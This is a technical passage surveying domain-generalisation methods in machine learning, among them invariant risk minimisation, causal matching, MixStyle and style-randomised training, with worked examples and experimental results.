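1. Choose a set $S$ of variables and predict $Y$ from them.
2. Test whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in every domain.
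3. Repeat this for every possible set, and keep the sets that pass.
4. Report only the variables that belong to all the surviving sets.

One example comes from experiments in which biologists switched off genes in yeast. The activity of a gene called YMR321C varied clearly more in the experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. When the researchers accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference, so the set containing that gene passed.

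The last step makes the method conservative. If all the domains are identical, many sets can pass, including the empty one, and the method returns the empty set. Everything it returns belongs to $S^*$ with a probability that the user sets in advance.

### Why predicting from the stable features can be optimal

Caution is useful for finding causes but bad for prediction, because it can leave a model with no variables to predict from. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, therefore changed the last step to choose, from the sets of variables that pass, the one with the smallest error on held-out data. When all domains are identical, their method uses every variable.

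They also proved that predicting from a stable set is the best possible strategy against an adversary. The proof relies on three assumptions:

- For some set $S^*$, the distribution of $Y$ given the variables in $S^*$ is the same in all training domains.
- The same holds in the test domain.
- $Y$ is a linear function of those variables plus independent noise. (A more general version of the theorem drops this one.)

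Let $\mathcal{P}$ contain all test distributions that satisfy the second assumption, apart from a technical condition. Let $\beta^{S^*}$ be the least-squares predictor that uses only $S^*$. The theorem is

$$\beta^{S^*} \in \arg\min_{\beta} \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\big].$$

An informal argument shows why. The expected error of $\beta^{S^*}$ is the noise variance $\sigma^2$ in every permitted domain. There is always a permitted domain in which the remaining variables are unrelated to $Y$, and no predictor has an error below $\sigma^2$ there. Every other predictor therefore has a worst-case risk of at least $\sigma^2$.

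This adversary can change the remaining variables almost without limit, but it can't change the relationship between $S^*$ and $Y$. That restriction is the second assumption, and no amount of training data can test it. If several sets of variables pass in training but only some of them will hold in the test domain, the training data don't show which. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues concede this, and believe that nothing substantial can be proved about domain generalisation without an assumption of this kind.

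They also compared average errors. Suppose one extra variable is an effect of $Y$, equal to $\gamma Y$ plus noise, where $\gamma$ differs between domains. If $\gamma$ averages zero, the stable predictor's average error is no higher than that of ordinary training. If the average is not zero, this is guaranteed only when $\gamma$ varies enough between domains. When $\gamma$ barely varies, using the extra variable can reduce the average error.

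### Three conditions that disagree

An image has no short list of variables to search through, so a network has to compute its own features $\Phi(X)$ from the pixels, with an invariance penalty pushing those features towards something stable. Researchers have proposed three conditions, and the earlier example of the shadow on a scan shows how they differ. Half the patients at one hospital are ill, compared with one in ten at the other.

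| What has to match across domains | Quantity | Shadow, half ill | Shadow, one in ten ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features overall | $P(\Phi(X))$ | 45% of scans | 17% of scans |
| The features within each class | $P(\Phi(X) \mid Y)$ | 80% of ill, 10% of healthy | 80% of ill, 10% of healthy |
| The best classifier | $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)]$ | 89% ill if present | 47% ill if present |

The shadow is a core feature that a doctor would want to use. It satisfies only the condition in the middle row, because the other two quantities also depend on how common the disease is.

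Domain-adversarial training matches the features overall. It has three parts: a feature extractor with weights $\theta_f$, a classifier that predicts the label from the features with loss $L_y$, and a second classifier that predicts the domain from the same features with loss $L_d$. Both classifiers learn in the usual way. The feature extractor learns to help the label classifier and hinder the domain classifier:

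$$\theta_f \;\leftarrow\; \theta_f - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The minus sign before $\lambda$ comes from a gradient-reversal layer, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced. On the way forward the layer passes the features on unchanged. On the way back it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the layer amounts to two deliberately incompatible equations, $R(x) = x$ and $dR/dx = -I$. Without the reversal, training would make the features of different domains easier to tell apart.

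The method was originally for domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled inputs from the test domain, but it works the same way between several training domains. Comparing the domains separately for each class matches their features within each class instead of overall.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues match the best classifier. Their own small example shows what they are after. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the target $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. In one training domain $\sigma^2$ is 10 and in the other it is 20. The least-squares predictors are as follows:

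| Inputs used | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $1.000\,X_1$ | $1.000\,X_1$ |
| $X_2$ | $0.952\,X_2$ | $0.976\,X_2$ |
| Both | $0.091\,X_1 + 0.909\,X_2$ | $0.048\,X_1 + 0.952\,X_2$ |

Only the predictor that uses the cause alone is the same in both domains. A model trained in the ordinary way relies mainly on $X_2$, so it fails badly if someone later sets $X_2$ to a million. Minimising the larger of the two training errors doesn't help, because this amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the domains, as Arjovsky and colleagues show.

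Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for features $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ such that $w$ is the best possible classifier for those features in every domain at once:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_d R^d(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^d(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for all } d,$$

where $R^d$ is the expected loss in domain $d$. This is hard to solve, since checking the constraint means training a new classifier in each domain whenever $\Phi$ changes. The practical version replaces the constraint with a gradient penalty:

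$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_d \Big( R^d(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^d(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor and $w$ is a dummy multiplier, fixed at 1. If scaling all predictions slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some domain, the gradient there isn't zero and the penalty is positive.

In the example, the predictor $cX_2$ has the lowest average squared error over both domains when $c \approx 0.968$. The gradient is then $+0.62$ where $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $-0.62$ where $\sigma^2 = 20$, so predictions should shrink a little in the first domain and stretch a little in the second. These gradients cancel in the average, so ordinary training leaves $c$ unchanged. The penalty adds their squares, which gives 0.78 before the multiplication by $\lambda$. For the predictor $X_1$, both gradients are exactly zero.

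Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a linear predictor that is invariant across the training domains is also invariant across all domains their causal model allows, if there are enough training domains (more inputs require more domains) and they differ in the right way. The researchers could not prove the same result for neural networks.

### Coloured digits

Their best-known experiment does use a neural network. It starts from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and builds each domain in three steps:

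1. Label the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as class 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 25%.
3. Colour the image red for class 1 and green for class 0, but use the wrong colour in 20% of cases in one training domain, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test domain.

Because of the label noise, a model that recognises digits perfectly by shape is right only 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, so it predicts the label better than shape does in both, but it agrees only 10% of the time in the test domain. The only evidence against colour in the training data is that its agreement with the label differs between the two domains, while shape's is 75% in both.

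| Model | Accuracy, training domains | Accuracy, test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

In the reversed domain, IRM's accuracy was within about six points of that of a network trained on images without colour, although nothing in its training identified colour as the feature to ignore. In the training domains, it was 16.6 points less accurate than ordinary training. If those figures also held for new images from the same domains, IRM would be more accurate overall only if at least a quarter of future images came from the reversed domain. That threshold is close to those for the conditional variance penalty on photographs.

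The experiment suits the method well because there is only one style feature, colour, and its link to the class visibly changes between the training domains. If colour had agreed with the label 90% of the time in both, it would have passed the test just as shape did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, notes that with all such methods, a spurious feature can look invariant too if the domains don't vary the right factors.

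IRM can also fail after fairly small changes to the experiment. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a version with two colours for each label and two ways of dividing the data into domains. In the first, each label had a single colour within a domain. In the second, each label's two colours appeared in a ratio of 60 to 40 in one domain and 40 to 60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training in either case, while a network given only grey images worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of the practical penalty in further variants, most clearly when colour was the stable feature and the digit wasn't. The penalty is weaker than the definition it stands in for because it only checks whether rescaling the predictions would help.

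### The direction of causation decides which condition is right

In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, matching the features given $Y$ would pick the wrong variable. Given $Y$, the effect $X_2$ has the same distribution in both training domains, with mean $Y$ and variance 1, while the cause $X_1$ has variance 5 in one and 10 in the other. In the shadow example, matching the best classifier would discard a good feature. The examples differ in causal direction, because $X_1$ causes $Y$ and the disease causes the shadow.

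Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out a general rule for a closely related problem. They assume that somebody has recorded the feature to ignore, or a stand-in for it, as a variable $Z$. In their product reviews, $Z$ is whether the review is positive or negative. Let $X(z)$ be the text that would have resulted if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

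$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

Nobody observes both versions of a review, so this can't be checked directly. But counterfactual invariance implies a pattern that ordinary data can show, and the pattern depends on the causal structure:

- If the class causes the text, predictions must be independent of $Z$ within each class, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.
- If the text causes the class, and a hidden common cause links $Z$ and $Y$, predictions must be independent of $Z$ overall, $f(X) \perp Z$.
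- If the text causes the class, and $Z$ and $Y$ go together only because of how someone selected the data, predictions must again be independent of $Z$ within each class. (This case also requires the link to be purely spurious.)

Suppose the task is to tell whether a review is about clothing, and clothing reviews happen to be more positive than others. The product causes the text. A model that recognises clothing perfectly, from words like "sleeve", will predict "clothing" more often for positive reviews. Requiring predictions to be independent of sentiment overall would rule out this model, even though its predictions are correct.

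Now suppose the task is to predict whether readers find a review helpful, so the text causes the label. Readers reward detail, and they are also more generous about the kinds of product that get positive reviews. Detail and positivity are unrelated overall, but among the reviews that readers found helpful, the negative ones had to be more detailed to be rated that way. The predictions of a model that judges only by detail are therefore independent of positivity overall, but not within each class.

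Veitch and colleagues turned each pattern into a penalty on the distance between the distributions of predictions for $Z = 0$ and $Z = 1$, either overall or within each class, and trained text classifiers on Amazon reviews. In one test, the class caused the text, and the researchers had planted a misleading signal in the words "the" and "a". Reversing the signal changed the predicted label for 1.4% of reviews with the within-class penalty. The best result with the overall penalty was 2.8%, with a large loss of accuracy. On real reviews, the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. The model that identified clothing was more sensitive to the swaps with the overall penalty than with no penalty. When the link between sentiment and label changed, the models with the matching penalty also performed best, though they lost some accuracy under the training conditions.

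The patterns are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, so a model can satisfy the right pattern and still depend on $Z$. A counterfactually invariant model also doesn't always have the best worst-case performance. If enthusiastic reviewers write longer reviews, and longer reviews really are more helpful, then length is useful in every domain, but a counterfactually invariant model has to ignore length because enthusiasm affects it.

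$Z$ is also not a domain label. Veitch and colleagues need data from only one domain, and they warn against treating the website a review came from as if it were the sentiment. When the class causes the input and the domains differ only in a common cause of $Z$ and $Y$, both approaches still lead to matching within each class. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data from several sources, applies either the overall or the within-class penalty, depending on the causal direction the user specifies. So this approach needs a correct belief about what causes what, besides domain labels.

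### A counterexample, and a reply

Even in the right causal setting, matching the features within each class can fail. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, give an example with two inputs, $x_1 = x_c + \alpha$ and $x_2 = \alpha$. The class is 1 if $x_c \geq 0$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is an offset that depends on the domain. The values are spread evenly over these ranges:

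| | Domain 1 ($\alpha = 1$) | Domain 2 ($\alpha = 2$) | New domain ($\alpha = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_c$, class 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| $x_c$, class 0 | −2 to 0 | −3 to −1 | −2 to 0 |
| $x_1$, class 1 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| $x_1$, class 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 |

In the training domains, $x_1$ has the same distribution within each class, and the rule "class 1 if $x_1 \geq 1.5$" makes no errors. In the new domain, the rule correctly classifies all of class 0 but only a quarter of class 1, the part where $x_1$ is between 1.5 and 2. If the classes are the same size, its accuracy is 62.5%. The feature $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $x_c$, gives 100% accuracy in every domain, but the condition excludes it because its distribution within each class differs between the training domains.

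IRM offers no protection here either. The same threshold on $x_1$ is optimal in both training domains, so its constraint is satisfied.

The example depends on a coincidence, since the offset exactly cancels the change in $x_c$. Mahajan and colleagues prove that when the distribution of $x_c$ within each class doesn't change, the within-class condition leads to features that generalise. But they also found failures that don't depend on such a coincidence. Their artificial data had a simple feature, whose noise level varied between domains, and a more complicated feature, a pattern of slabs, whose link to the class was stable. In the new domain, the simple feature was pure noise. Ordinary training scored 57.6% there, three methods that match features within each class scored between 55.9% and 64.7%, and three that match them overall scored between 53.0% and 63.1%. They suspect that networks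 learn the simple feature first, and that training then satisfies the penalty by shifting that feature slightly instead of removing it.

Their reply is to compare the same object across domains. If $j$ and $k$ are data points from different domains that show the same object, the penalty is the sum of

$$\big\lVert \Phi(x_j) - \Phi(x_k) \big\rVert^2$$

over all such pairs. An object with $x_c = 1.5$ has $x_1 = 2.5$ in domain 1 and $x_1 = 3.5$ in domain 2, so the penalty rejects $x_1$. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is 1.5 both times. On the slab data, matching points with the same slab value raised accuracy in the new domain to 77.8%. That comparison is generous to the method, because the slab value is the very feature the network is supposed to discover.

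This is Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's idea of grouping by object, with the views now spread over several domains. It needs both domain labels and object IDs. For data without IDs, Mahajan and colleagues developed MatchDG, an algorithm that infers the pairs. It first matches images of the same class at random across domains. It then trains a network to bring matched images together and push different classes apart, and uses the network's features to find better matches. After several rounds of this, it trains the classifier. On rotated digits and pictures of clothes, where the true matches are known, more than half of them were among the ten nearest candidates. The algorithm assumes that images of one class have more similar core features than images of different classes.

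Mahajan and colleagues also prove that different choices of core features can produce exactly the same data, even when every domain and object is recorded, so no algorithm can completely remove the doubt about which features are core.

### Core features that go missing

A model can also be stable across the training domains because it uses too few of the causes of $Y$. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) prove in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* that such a model can pass the invariance test in training and still fail later. Their follow-up paper, *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (2024), gives the example of disease spread, which depends on both vaccination rates and public health policy. If policy was similar in all the training domains, a model that uses only vaccination rates seems stable until policy changes.

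Their remedy is to learn two sets of features, one for core and one for style, which together keep all the information about $Y$ and are independent of each other given $Y$ within each domain. Putting two causes of $Y$ in different sets would break this independence. If the disease spreads fast despite high vaccination, policy was probably lax, so vaccination and policy are related once $Y$ is known. Coughing is unrelated to both given $Y$, so it can be separated from them. Independence alone doesn't determine which set is core, so the 2022 method adds a penalty like that of IRM to keep style out of the core set.

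### Stability in some domains but not others

All these methods look for features that are stable in every training domain. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that this becomes too strict as domains accumulate. They write the goal of matching features within each class as

$$\max_\Phi \; I(\Phi; Y) - \lambda \sum_{i<j} I\big(\Phi; D \mid Y, D \in \{i,j\}\big),$$

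where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Each pair of domains adds a penalty that can't be negative. Three domains make 3 pairs and ten make 45, so the best achievable value can only fall or stay the same. They prove that when the features match exactly, the information they carry about the class can't rise as domains are added.

If outlines are reliable in sketches and cartoons, and texture is reliable in photographs and paintings, matching features across all four domains could discard both. Nguyen and colleagues instead train several small networks, called experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight for a given image. The penalty compares two domains only to the extent that the router sends both to the same expert, so one expert can keep outlines and another texture. In their experiments, models with a single global invariance became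 more accurate and then less accurate as domains were added, while their own method stayed robust.

The theorem alone doesn't show that global invariance is a mistake. Any method that drops a style feature must lose information about the class, and the theorem doesn't distinguish that loss from the loss of something useful. The decline in accuracy is better evidence, but the total training budget was fixed, so some of the decline may come from having fewer examples of each domain. The new principle also carries a risk, because the router has to choose experts for an image from an unseen domain by its appearance, and an image that looks like a sketch may come from a domain where outlines are misleading.

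*Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) departs further from the original idea. It treats stability across training domains as a property of the data that happened to be observed, and instead scores each feature by its estimated causal effect on the prediction target. This requires each feature to represent the same thing in every domain. If the fifth number in a network's output tracks ear shape in photographs but line thickness in sketches, comparing its effect across the two is meaningless, even if its distribution looks stable.

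## Training on many styles

An invariance penalty increases the loss when a model relies on style. The other option is to change the training data so that relying on style doesn't lower the loss.

Suppose someone gives each training image a style by lottery, whatever its class and whatever object it shows. The style $S$ is then independent of both the class $Y$ and the core features $C$, so

$$P(Y \mid C, S) = P(Y \mid C).$$

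The best prediction from core and style features together is now the same as the best prediction from core features alone, and ordinary training will tend towards it. With the coloured digits, a coin toss could decide whether each digit is red or green. Colour would then agree with the label half the time, and a network could do no better than judge by shape. This method doesn't require domain labels, IDs, a penalty weight or knowledge of how colour and class were linked in the original data.

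The number of styles matters too. A network trained only on red and green digits could learn a separate rule for each colour and have no good rule for blue. With thousands of colours, a single rule that works for all of them is probably easier to learn, and a new colour is more likely to resemble one in the training data.

The lottery is essential. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's greyscale copies misled ordinary training because they showed only elephants.

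*Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) argues that more diverse training domains reduce the need for special models or algorithms. It credits large, diverse datasets with the success of commercial face recognition and camera-based driving systems. Because collecting such data is often expensive or impossible, much of the research tries to make new styles from existing images.

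### Style as channel statistics

To make a new style, one has to change an image's style without changing the object in it. Convolutional networks offer a way to do this. Each layer of such a network produces a set of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that shows how strongly one kind of pattern is present at each position. If $x_{c,h,w}$ is the value of channel $c$ at row $h$ and column $w$, the channel's mean and standard deviation are

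$$\mu_c(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} x_{c,h,w}, \qquad \sigma_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\big(x_{c,h,w} - \mu_c(x)\big)^2}.$$

These two numbers measure how much of a pattern an image contains and how unevenly the pattern is spread, but not where it is. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (Huang and Belongie, 2017) gives the example of a channel that detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high mean in that channel, whatever it depicts.

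Their method gives an image $x$ the style of another image $y$ by replacing the statistics of every channel:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y).$$

Suppose a channel has the value 1 in half the positions of a photograph and 3 in the other half, so its mean is 2 and standard deviation is 1. If the same channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in the painting, the photograph's values become 6 and 14. The high values are still in the same places, so the scene keeps its layout. A second network, the decoder, then turns the altered channels back into a picture.

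Two studies provide evidence that these statistics capture style. Huang and Belongie found that style-transfer networks learned faster when they standardised the channels of each image separately rather than across a whole batch. This advantage persisted when all the training images had the same contrast, but shrank a lot when they all had the same style. Zhou and colleagues plotted the statistics of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches from an early part of a classifier, and found that the four domains formed separate clusters. In the last part of the network, the statistics varied with the class instead.

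### Repainted photographs

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used this technique to create Stylized-ImageNet. They repainted every photograph in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, in the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434.

The researchers created Stylized-ImageNet after finding that image networks relied on texture more than people did. They had people and networks classify pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard image network. For a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the figure was 81%.

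The table shows how often the correct class was among the network's five best guesses.

| Training images | Tested on photographs | Tested on repainted images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Repainted images | 82.6% | 79.0% |

Geirhos and colleagues found that training a network on repainted images instead of photographs lowered its accuracy on photographs by 10 points and raised its accuracy on repainted images by 63. Training on both kinds together recovered most of the loss, giving 92.1% on photographs. Further training on photographs alone raised this to 93.3%, slightly above the original network. The network trained only on repainted images also did better than the original on almost every distortion they tested, including kinds of noise that were not in its training data, but it did worse on blurred images.

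The claim about texture has held up less well. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the elephant skin in such pictures also contains small shapes and covers the background as well as the cat. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert's team therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces.

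| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic network lost far more accuracy when small pieces of an image were shuffled than when smoothing reduced the texture, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of parts. The comparison is a little uneven because, by their own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in an image, while the finer shuffle left only 18% of the shape.

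This changes the explanation for Stylized-ImageNet's success more than it changes the result. Geirhos's team also tested networks that can use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The right class was among these networks' top five predictions for 70% of photographs but only 10% of repainted images, so repainting removes most of the local information, including both texture and small shapes. Burgert and colleagues also cite evidence that repainting may make networks more robust regardless of how much they rely on shape.

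Their results for other kinds of image are more of a problem for training on random styles, because random textures and colours would hide information that the task needs. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied much more on texture, since fields and residential areas differ mainly in their surface patterns. On most of the medical datasets, accuracy fell substantially without colour.

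### Mixed styles and hardest styles

MixStyle, the method of Zhou and colleagues, needs no paintings and no decoder. It blends the styles of training images inside the classifier while the classifier is learning:

1. For each image $x$, pick another training image $\tilde x$ at random, or from a different domain if domain labels are available.
2. Draw a random weight $w$ between 0 and 1, usually close to one end, so that one of the two styles dominates.
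3. Mix the statistics of each channel: $\mu_{\text{mix}} = w\,\mu(x) + (1-w)\,\mu(\tilde x)$ and $\sigma_{\text{mix}} = w\,\sigma(x) + (1-w)\,\sigma(\tilde x)$.
4. Give $x$ the mixed statistics, keep its label, and continue through the network.

This happens in about half of the training steps and never at test time. The researchers tested it on PACS, a set of 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four domains, by training on three domains and testing on the fourth.

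| Test domain | Ordinary training | MixStyle, no domain labels | MixStyle, domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 77.0% | 82.3% | 84.1% |
| Cartoons | 75.9% | 79.0% | 78.8% |
| Photographs | 96.0% | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| Sketches | 69.2% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Average | 79.5% | 82.8% | 83.7% |

MixStyle achieved most of its gain without domain labels. Unlike the conditional variance penalty, it also did not reduce accuracy under the training conditions, where accuracy on held-out images was 99.5% with ordinary training and 99.6% with MixStyle. But it needed to mix images from different domains. When both images always came from the same domain, average accuracy was only 80.4%.

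The effect of mixing also depends on where in the network it takes place. The network has four blocks of layers, and the results in the table come from mixing after the first three. Also mixing after the last block lowered accuracy to 75.6%, below that of ordinary training, because the statistics there carry information about the class. On a different task, recognising the same person on different cameras, mixing after the first two blocks worked best, so researchers have to find out for each task which statistics are style.

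MixStyle can only produce styles that lie between those of the images it mixes. If a channel's mean is 2 in one image and 6 in another, the mixed mean can take any value from 2 to 6 but never 10. If the mean is the same in all the training images, mixing leaves it unchanged. MixStyle therefore can't simulate a shift in a direction in which the training styles don't already vary.

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, go beyond the existing styles by searching for images that the current model finds difficult. They start from a single training domain and try to minimise the worst-case risk over all distributions within a set distance of it. Solving this directly is infeasible, so they alternate between two phases. They first train the model for a while. Then they alter each image $x_0$ with label $y_0$, step by step, to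 increase

$$\ell(\theta; (x, y_0)) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert g(x) - g(x_0) \rVert^2,$$

where $g(x)$ stands for the features in the network's last hidden layer. The altered images join the training set with their original labels, and the cycle repeats. A small $\gamma$ allows large changes.

The distance constraint is meant to keep the object the same. It measures distance between features instead of pixels, because changing the background colour alters many pixels but ideally few features. Changing the label counts as an infinite distance. In tests on new domains, limiting feature distance worked better than limiting pixel changes.

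Volpi and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on four other digit datasets. Their method did better than ordinary training on three of them, including photographed house numbers, which look very different from MNIST, but worse on USPS, which is very similar to MNIST. They suspect a trade-off between performance on distant domains and on near ones. Since nobody knows in advance how distant a new domain will be, they also trained several models with different values of $\gamma$ and used the most confident one for each image.

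The loss depends on an image only through the features $g(x)$, so an altered image can raise the loss only by moving those features. The constraint limits how far they move, but it doesn't distinguish a change in the ink from a change in the shape of the digit. If the search turns a 3 into something closer to an 8, the image is still labelled a 3 in the training set. The researchers show that when $\gamma$ is large, the method approximates ordinary training plus a penalty on how sensitive the loss is to the features.

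### Which styles to use

Earlier studies of repainting reached different conclusions about how many styles to use and which ones. Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, compared the options under the same conditions. They trained networks on street scenes from a video game to assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or person, and tested them on three collections of real street photographs. The score for a class is the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the total area they cover. The final score is an average over classes and collections, out of 100.

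The number of styles mattered most. Repainting each scene in one of 15 styles helped, but simple random changes to brightness, contrast and colour helped about as much. Making three versions of each scene from the same 15 styles helped more. Making one version of each scene from a pool of 10,000 styles helped most, raising the score from 23.1 to 32.5.

The complexity of the paintings made almost no difference. Pools of 10,000 simple, medium and complex paintings gave scores of 32.1, 32.2 and 32.2. An earlier study had recommended choosing paintings by complexity, but Eisenhardt and colleagues think complexity matters only when the pool is small.

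Styles taken from paintings worked better than styles taken from other scenes in the game, and even better than styles taken from the real photographs used for testing. The photographs should have worked best if the aim were to imitate the test domain, so this result supports the idea that a model needs variety more than realism.

The researchers then added three smaller improvements to the pool of 10,000 styles.

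| Training images | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original game scenes | 23.1 |
| Repainted, 10,000 styles | 32.5 |
| Same, plus random colour changes | 32.9 |
| Same, plus several versions of each scene | 32.9 |
| Same, plus 20% original scenes | 33.0 |
| All of these together | 34.4 |

The style pool accounts for 9.3 of the 11.3 points gained. These results come from a small network, and the advantage over simple colour changes varied across other network designs. In one test with a larger convolutional network, colour changes alone raised the score from 31.5 to 37.9, and the full recipe raised it to 40.7. With a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, the corresponding scores were 35.1, 36.5 and 40.0.

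The gains were also uneven across classes. On one of the larger networks, the score for roads rose from 45 to 80, while the score for trains fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Trains are rare in the data, and Eisenhardt and colleagues warn that repainting can damage small objects and make classes indistinguishable if they differ mainly in texture. On the largest network, more complicated methods with extra losses or modules scored between 42.4 and 47.5, compared with 41.4 for repainting. Training on many styles therefore helps considerably without a penalty, but other techniques can still improve the results.

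Image generators can now produce more varied styles than channel statistics allow. In *Domain Generalization for Style-Debiased Object Detection via Label-Consistent Training across Multiple Styles*, Zhang, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) used these generators to redraw street scenes in 20 styles, from oil painting to building blocks, producing about 180,000 new images. They trained a network to find cars, people and other objects. Increasing the number of versions of each scene from 5 to 21, including the original, raised the network's average detection score by 4.2 points, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

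They also added a penalty that makes the features of the different versions more similar, but it contributed only 0.2 points. Showing the network several versions of a scene in the same training step, without any penalty, contributed 2.5 points.

### Where new styles fall short

A stronger change of style isn't always better. In *Rethinking Feature Perturbation in Single-Source Domain Generalization*, Benelmostafa and Baroud (2026) compared nine ways of altering a network's channels during training, all with the same small object detector. They trained one set of detectors on photographs and tested them on clip art, watercolours and a different collection of photographs. They trained another set to find damaged insulators on power lines in clear weather, then tested those detectors in snow, rain and fog.

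Three of the methods, including MixStyle, change only the mean and standard deviation of each channel. All three raised the average score on the first task. MixStyle raised it from 6.2 to 8.0, with nearly all of the gain coming from the clip art and watercolours. In bad weather, all three lowered the average from 47.1 to between 44.7 and 45.9, improving scores in snow but reducing them in rain and fog. MixStyle also lowered the score in clear weather from 71.2 to 64.7, so although it had no side effects on PACS, it can have them on other tasks.

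Two methods that alter the channels' spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine waves that make up a pattern, raised the average on both tasks, though only by 1.3 and 1.6 points in bad weather. Benelmostafa and Baroud also varied the strength of the change in one of these methods. The strongest version moved the features more than three times as far as the weakest, and the score on the first task fell from 13.7 to 10.4. The weather dataset has only 1,600 images, so differences of a point or two may not mean much, but the results do not support the idea that any change of style will work.

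A more basic objection is that channel statistics are only one kind of style. Replacing them deliberately preserves the spatial arrangement of the image, so posture, viewpoint and background objects stay the same. The motionless adults in the stick-figure pictures remain motionless. A cow in a pasture may lose its green surroundings, but it still stands below a horizon and next to a fence, and a network can still use both.

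The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this objection. Going from 5 to 21 versions raised the detection score by 7.4 points on street scenes with artificial fog and by 3.9 points on those with artificial rain, where mainly the appearance changes. The gain was 1.2 points on photographs from another dataset, with different cameras and streets. The generators had kept every object in place because moving objects would have made their position labels wrong.

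In principle, random variation works for any feature that can be varied. Editing software can put a cow on a beach, and if it varies the backgrounds of all animals in the same way, the background no longer predicts the species. But someone has to think of every feature that might change, such as background or posture, a difficulty that random styles seemed to avoid. The edits must also leave the label correct. Zhang's team had people compare every generated image with its original and regenerate those with missing, displaced or deformed objects.

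### Variety from the web

One way to vary many style features at once is to collect photographs from the web instead of making images. The photographs differ in posture, background, camera and much else, and nobody has to list these differences in advance.

CLIP, the best-known example, learned to match images with their captions, and it can classify new images by comparing them with a description of each class. For most image classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet fairly well. CLIP loses much less accuracy under such shifts than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. But it differs from those classifiers in several ways, including its training images, use of language and loss function, any of which might explain its smaller drop in accuracy.

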